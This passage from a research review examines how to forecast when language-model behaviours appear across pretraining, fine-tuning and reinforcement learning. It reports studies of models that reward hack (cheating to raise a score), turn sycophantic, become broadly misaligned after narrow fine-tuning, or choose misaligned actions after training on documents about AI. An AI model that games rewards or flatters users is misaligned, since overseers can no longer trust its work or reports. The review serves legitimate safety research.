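| AI behaves well | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 24 |
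| AI behaves well | An extra billion tokens at the end | 0.5 billion | 1 | 1 | 15 |

(Post-training here means instruction tuning followed by training on preferred and rejected answers. The last column is for prompts that gave the models no role.)

The documents clearly changed the models' disposition, at least as expressed in multiple-choice answers, but had much less effect on general competence. After post-training, the models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven standard benchmarks. Tice and colleagues emphasize that their questions measure what the models are inclined to choose, and that models this small couldn't carry out sophisticated misbehavior.

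Guessing would give 50% on these questions, so the increase from 45% to 51% could simply mean that the model lost a slight preference for the aligned answer. The late additions produced results well above 50%, which are harder to explain this way.

A theory based on the number of examples fails badly here, because the model with 5.5 billion synthetic tokens about misbehaving AI changed far less than the one with 0.5 billion. Recency can't be the whole explanation, because both models received the same synthetic documents during midtraining. The only planned difference was that the model with more tokens had already seen 5 billion tokens of similar text. That model became less misaligned early in midtraining, which the researchers can't explain, and after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the model with no added documents. The researchers suggest that early exposure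 may make a behavior easier for later training to remove, but with only one seed per condition, some of the differences could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether the change was gradual or sudden. Whenever the researchers added synthetic documents during pretraining or midtraining, the documents made up about 1% of the text, so there are no results for different amounts that could reveal a threshold. During midtraining, the models typically reached their final rates early, but the researchers tested them only once every 8.4 billion tokens. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice practice, so some of the early change may have come from the models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

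In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) report a preliminary experiment at the AI company Anthropic with finer measurements. They further trained pretrained models on synthetic documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way that violates its intent. The other set described Claude as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking, so any change in behavior required out-of-context reasoning.

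In the largest model of the main series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. These are graded changes in disposition, so whether reward hacking counts as having appeared depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it appeared during training on the first set, but with a threshold of 10%, it never appeared. Most of the change happened within the first 64 training steps, or about 59 million tokens. That is fast, but all of those tokens came from the synthetic documents, so the speed is weak evidence about ordinary pretraining.

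Model size affected the models' reasoning more than their behavior. Documents about reward hacking made explicit reasoning about maximizing reward more common in every model, with larger increases in larger models. In the largest, it rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. Reward hacking itself didn't follow this pattern, since the second-largest model showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why. Larger models may therefore be better at connecting facts from training to a new situation without being proportionally more inclined to act on them.

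Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, including nearly all of the increase in deceptive behavior. A disposition that appears during pretraining may therefore be gone before release, so a forecast has to specify which stage of training it refers to. The researchers also caution that they used an unusually large amount of text on one subject.

Sycophancy, the tendency to defer to what a user says, depends on the training stage in a similar way. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that one measure of sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when instruction data entered midtraining. In a model from the Apertus family, sycophancy stayed low through 15 trillion tokens and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with instruction tuning. In a third family, it was present from the first saved copy and showed no trend.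 The schedule of training data would have helped predict two of these onsets, but the total number of tokens would not have helped predict any of them.

Even a correct forecast of how sycophantic a model becomes wouldn't reveal which questions trigger sycophancy. The final model's pattern of sycophancy across questions formed in post-training and had little in common with the pattern during pretraining, even in models that were already quite sycophantic then.

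### An untested forecast

No published study appears to have predicted the onset of any of these skills from training data and then checked the prediction. Berglund and colleagues wanted to make such forecasts possible, and Chaudhary and colleagues fitted a curve to existing models. Tice and colleagues predicted that text about misbehaving AI would make models worse, but not how much text it would take.

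Tice and colleagues' filtered training set would be a good place to start because it contains little writing about AI. Researchers could add an invented fact about how a model's developer trains it, at several frequencies, and use unrelated facts of similar difficulty to predict how many exposures the model needs. They would then test separately whether the model can state the fact, whether it applies the fact to itself, and whether its choices change. The frequency theory predicts only the first of these without further assumptions. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, so four frequencies with two seeds each would take about 160,000 hours at that model size. Smaller models would need much less GPU time, but they might never learn to apply the fact to themselves.

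## Behaviors produced by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers keep training a language model after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Some of the behaviors people most want to forecast, such as cheating on a test, can arise during these stages, when the assumptions behind $D = \tau/p$ no longer hold.

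### Assumptions that fail after pretraining

In pretraining, the use frequency $p$ is a property of the text and doesn't change as the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, as AlphaZero does when it plays against itself. If a trick appears in one of every thousand answers, its $p$ is 1/1000, and $p$ grows as the model learns to use the trick. Fine-tuning data are usually fixed in advance, but are often so narrow that their frequencies are barely related to those of ordinary text.

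The theory also assumes that a network starts with no skills, whereas a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs. The number of examples it takes to produce a behavior therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do. In work by Ji and colleagues (2025), models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining. Tice and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the effect grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

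Reinforcement learning replaces prediction loss with a reward, so it favors skills that raise the reward, whether or not they help predict text. Changing the program that computes the reward can therefore make a behavior appear or disappear with no change to the pretraining text.

### How the starting probability affects onset

A simple calculation illustrates how much the learning rule matters, though it is not a finding about real models. Suppose a behavior earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Let $x$ be the probability that the model shows the behavior, and let $p_0$ be that probability when reinforcement learning starts. A single adjustable number $\theta$, called a logit, sets $x$ through $x = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$.

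The average reward is then $x$. Plain policy gradient, the most basic method, changes $\theta$ in proportion to the slope of the average reward, which is $x(1-x)$. Since $x$ responds to $\theta$ with the same slope, the two factors multiply:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning speed. For a rare behavior, the time until $x$ reaches 50% is roughly $1/(\eta p_0)$. Rarity slows learning both because the model seldom earns the reward and because a probability near zero changes little when the logit changes.

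Replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology, has only one of these factors:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\,x(1-x)$$

Methods that rescale the gradient to cancel the second effect take time $\ln(1/p_0 - 1)/\eta$ to reach 50%. They follow the same S-curve as Nam and colleagues' solvable model of parity learning, with $p_0$ in place of a skill's starting strength.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, falls in between. It compares a group of attempts at the same problem and divides by the spread of their scores, which gives rare successes more weight. With very large groups, the time to 50% is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_0}$.

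| Learning rule | Time to 50% if $p_0 = 10^{-3}$ | Time to 50% if $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1,013 | 1,000,027 | about 1,000 |
| GRPO with very large groups | 63 | 2,000 | about 32 |
| Replicator dynamics | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 |

(The times are in units of $1/\eta$, which means something different for each rule, so only the ratios are comparable.)

A forecaster who knows $p_0$ exactly could therefore still be wrong by a factor of hundreds about how much longer the rarer behavior takes. Monitoring might not help much either. Under plain policy gradient with $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, the behavior's probability is still below 0.1% after 99.9% of the time to onset. It then rises from 10% to 50% in the last 13 of about a million units of time. Someone who sampled 100 answers at regular intervals would probably not see the behavior until training was almost over.

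Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so the replicator result underestimates how long very rare behaviors take to appear. With 1,000 attempts per update, a behavior with $p_0 = 10^{-6}$ occurs about once in 1,000 updates, and training cannot reinforce it until it first occurs.

Onset time also depends on the reward for other answers. If they already average 0.9, the behavior's advantage is only 0.1, and under both plain policy gradient and replicator dynamics, onset takes ten times as long as it would if they received no reward. If their average reward rises to match the behavior's, the behavior stops spreading.

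### Evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills

If reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of things a model can already do, pretraining frequencies stay relevant because they help determine $p_0$. The best-known evidence for this view uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

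*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). So training made some solutions more common and others harder to find.

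The original models' success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. The researchers read the reasoning behind one original model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and for 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. On a harder competition exam, the original model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts, which suggests that the smaller model learned some new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning could do the same.

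Even if reinforcement learning only amplifies behaviors a model already has, the most frequent behavior doesn't always become dominant. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on several sets of solved math problems, each with a recognizable format. During reinforcement learning, the models converged on one format and largely stopped using the others. In one case, a format that made up 28% of the answers at the start displaced one that made up 62%.

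The model usually converged on the most accurate format, as expected if reward decides the outcome. But when the researchers doubled the amount of one dataset in pretraining, the model converged on that dataset's format, even though it was less accurate and the formats' initial shares had hardly changed. The result also depended on model size. With the same pretraining mixture, a model with 150 million parameters converged on a simple style of computer code, while one with a billion converged on ordinary language, its least common format. The formats came from the pretraining data, but neither their frequency nor their accuracy reliably predicted which one a model would converge on.

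### Learning new combinations

The main opposing evidence comes from tasks that combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine them, and the ability carried over to new settings.

Other experiments found no such effect. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts only if the model had first learned from worked examples with two parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on single skills improved performance little or not at all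 on chains of different skills, while training on the chains themselves clearly helped.

Qu's own experiment suggests why the results conflict. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Qu taught three small models to do each operation alone, then gave some copies of the models 100 examples of problems that combine the two. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions.

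| Model | Examples of combinations | Success before reinforcement learning (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 31.1 |

Every model in the table could do each operation alone almost perfectly, but without examples of combinations, no model succeeded in any of 9,600 attempts on the test problems. If the success rate on the combined task were the product of the success rates on the two operations, it would have been close to 100% from the start.

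The Gemma model improved anyway because it could already solve a few of the training problems occasionally. According to its training logs, before reinforcement learning it had solved six of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so its starting probability of success, $p_0$, was about one in 20,000. A test of 9,600 attempts had only about a one-in-three chance of revealing an ability that rare. If $p_0$ were $10^{-6}$, a tester would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

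Testing the components can also underestimate what a model will learn from reinforcement learning. Qu trained other copies on examples that contained the second operation only in combinations. After 300 such examples, the copies failed almost every test of that operation alone, but they solved 0.1% to 0.5% of the combined problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to reconcile the two sides by training models entirely on data they controlled. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on math problems that required 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations,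 raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points. Pass@128 also rose on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond what the model could do.

In the illustration above, $p_0$ is measured once and each behavior spreads independently of the others, but here, learning one kind of problem made success on harder ones more likely. A forecast based only on how often the original model solved the hardest problems would have predicted that the onset would come much later than it did, or never.

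The same researchers also found a case in which pretraining exposure determined what reinforcement learning could teach a model. They varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple two-step problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on harder problems, half of them in that setting. The model didn't learn to solve the harder problems in that setting when the simple ones made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it could solve even those with 20 operations. This is good evidence that how rare something is in pretraining still affects what a model can learn afterward, although the threshold could be anywhere between 0.1% and 1%.

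The order of learning may be easier to predict than the timing. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. During reinforcement learning, models mastered solutions that split the work evenly between subtasks before they mastered long, unbalanced chains. Someone who knew the structure of the solutions could use this pattern to guess the order in which a model would learn new ones.

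Whether reinforcement learning amplifies existing behaviors or creates new ones may also depend on when in training it is applied. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), many common assumptions about reinforcement learning are artifacts of the current training process. Qu reports that in those experiments, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mostly made existing solutions more likely. Applied directly to models saved during pretraining, it also made them more likely to solve a problem when given many attempts.

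### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can produce behavior that none of its examples contain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure computer code. The model then sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

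The effect also appears with training data other than code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts on other subjects to test three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. All three also became more likely to give a fixed set of bad answers written by the medical model. The effect therefore seems to depend more on something in the original model than on the subject of the examples.

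Counting how often insecure code appears in pretraining text wouldn't have predicted this. One proposed explanation is that pretraining text links many kinds of bad conduct to the same kinds of people, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write like one of them. If that's right, a forecaster should measure how strongly the text associates carelessness or malice in one area with bad conduct in others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues caution that this explanation may be more correlational than mechanistic.

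The internal activations that a question produced in a model before the harmful fine-tuning could explain 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in later alignment scores. But the researchers fitted this relationship to the scores of models that were already misaligned, so it can help predict which questions will get worse answers, but not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment or how soon. The pretrained model's own alignment scores were less informative, with an average correlation with the later scores of about 0.3 on the larger sets of questions, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation.

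Risky data is also hard to identify by looking for harmful examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some.

Changing the pretraining text doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment, at least in the one way researchers have tried. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining models on documents about well-behaved AI made them choose misaligned actions far less often before fine-tuning, but did not make them resistant to emergent misalignment. A model's behavior before fine-tuning can therefore be a poor predictor of how easily fine-tuning will change it.

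The timing may be easier to predict from measurements taken during the run. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites experiments by Turner and colleagues (2025) in which models learned internal directions for misalignment within a narrow window of fine-tuning steps. It also cites Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that the size of the gradient peaked well before the behavior changed. This peak could serve as an early warning, much like Howe's previous-token head, but researchers would need to know how often harmless fine-tuning produces the same peak.

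Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe a more gradual relationship, in which misalignment usually rose as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell, tracking the logarithm of that loss. The two accounts are compatible if the loss falls quickly during a short part of training. In that case, forecasts based on fine-tuning loss would probably be more reliable than forecasts based on training steps. Pretraining statistics don't provide either quantity, because both depend on the fine-tuning data and settings.

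### Reward hacking

Misalignment can also follow from behavior that no one put into the training data, such as reward hacking, or cheating to raise a score. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of misalignment, and Tice and colleagues cite this study as evidence that emergent misalignment can occur in realistic post-training.

A forecast would have to cover both when the model learns to cheat and when the effects of cheating then spread to other situations. Pretraining text can influence when the model learns to cheat by changing $p_0$. For example, Hu and colleagues' documents about reward hacking raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%. In the illustration, that increase would let the rate reach 50% in about 45% less time under plain policy gradient and 24% less under replicator dynamics.

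But the advantage of cheating over honest work matters at least as much. If cheating always earns full reward and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, cheating has an advantage of 0.8. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, the advantage falls to 0.05 and cheating spreads 16 times more slowly. The same model could therefore learn to cheat quickly on hard tasks and very slowly on easy ones. The scoring program matters too. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers reduced reward hacking, with no change to the pretraining data.

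Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests will also start to deceive users. The frequency of cheating in pretraining text doesn't indicate this, and the results on emergent misalignment suggest that such effects can extend far beyond the original task.

### Forecasting onset by fine-tuning smaller models

Fine-tuning can also help predict what larger models will do without it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which small models do no better than chance when given a few examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on such a task let weaker models beat chance, and more fine-tuning data moved this onset to still weaker models. The researchers measured the onset at several amounts of data and extrapolated to predict where it would occur without fine-tuning.

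They defined onset as the pretraining loss at which accuracy starts to rise above its baseline. With $n$ fine-tuning examples, they modeled this loss as

$$E(n) = C + k\,(\ln n)^a$$

where $C$, $k$ and $a$ are fitted constants. To predict the onset for a model that only sees examples in its prompt, they set $n$ to the number of those examples.

The researchers fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. The four tasks were GSM8K, the MMLU exam, a test of common-sense questions and a test of whether sentences are grammatical. On all four, the loss at which the ability was predicted to appear was within 0.1 of the true value, which was their standard for success.

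To see how far ahead the method works, the researchers removed the most capable small models from the fit. The forecasts still succeeded with models that had used a fraction of the training compute of the first model past the onset:

| Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| Grammar test | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

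These are the longest successful forecasts, but one shorter forecast on GSM8K, made from a later starting point, narrowly failed.

Snell and colleagues also used the method to compare two OpenLLaMA series pretrained on different text. From the second series' 3-billion-parameter models, they forecast that it would reach the onset on MMLU at a higher loss on a shared test text than the first series would. Results from the larger models confirmed the forecast.

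These tests were all retrospective because the larger models already existed. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they couldn't check. No Llama 2 model could solve more than a tiny fraction of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They fine-tuned the three public sizes and predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. To test this, Meta would have had to train a larger model on the same data.

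That forecast also shows how much a small error in loss can matter. The predicted onset was about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model, and reaching it would take 4.6 times as many parameters. An error of 0.1 at that point would therefore change the predicted size by a factor of nearly three. (The factor would be smaller for small models, whose loss falls faster as they grow.)

Van Adrichem and colleagues' hinted scaling laws later extended forecasts across a thousandfold gap in training compute, although they used hints instead of fine-tuning. Qu cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy after supervised fine-tuning can be a poor predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. Success over many attempts and loss on new examples predicted it much better.

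Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of a skill or reveals one the model already has. If it reveals existing skills, their method may work better for abilities like arithmetic than for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting over many steps as an agent. The method also requires a set of correct examples, and it predicts what a model will be able to do when prompted, not what it will tend to do. To forecast deception this way, researchers would have to fine-tune small models on examples of deception, which could also make those models misaligned in ways that affect the measurement.
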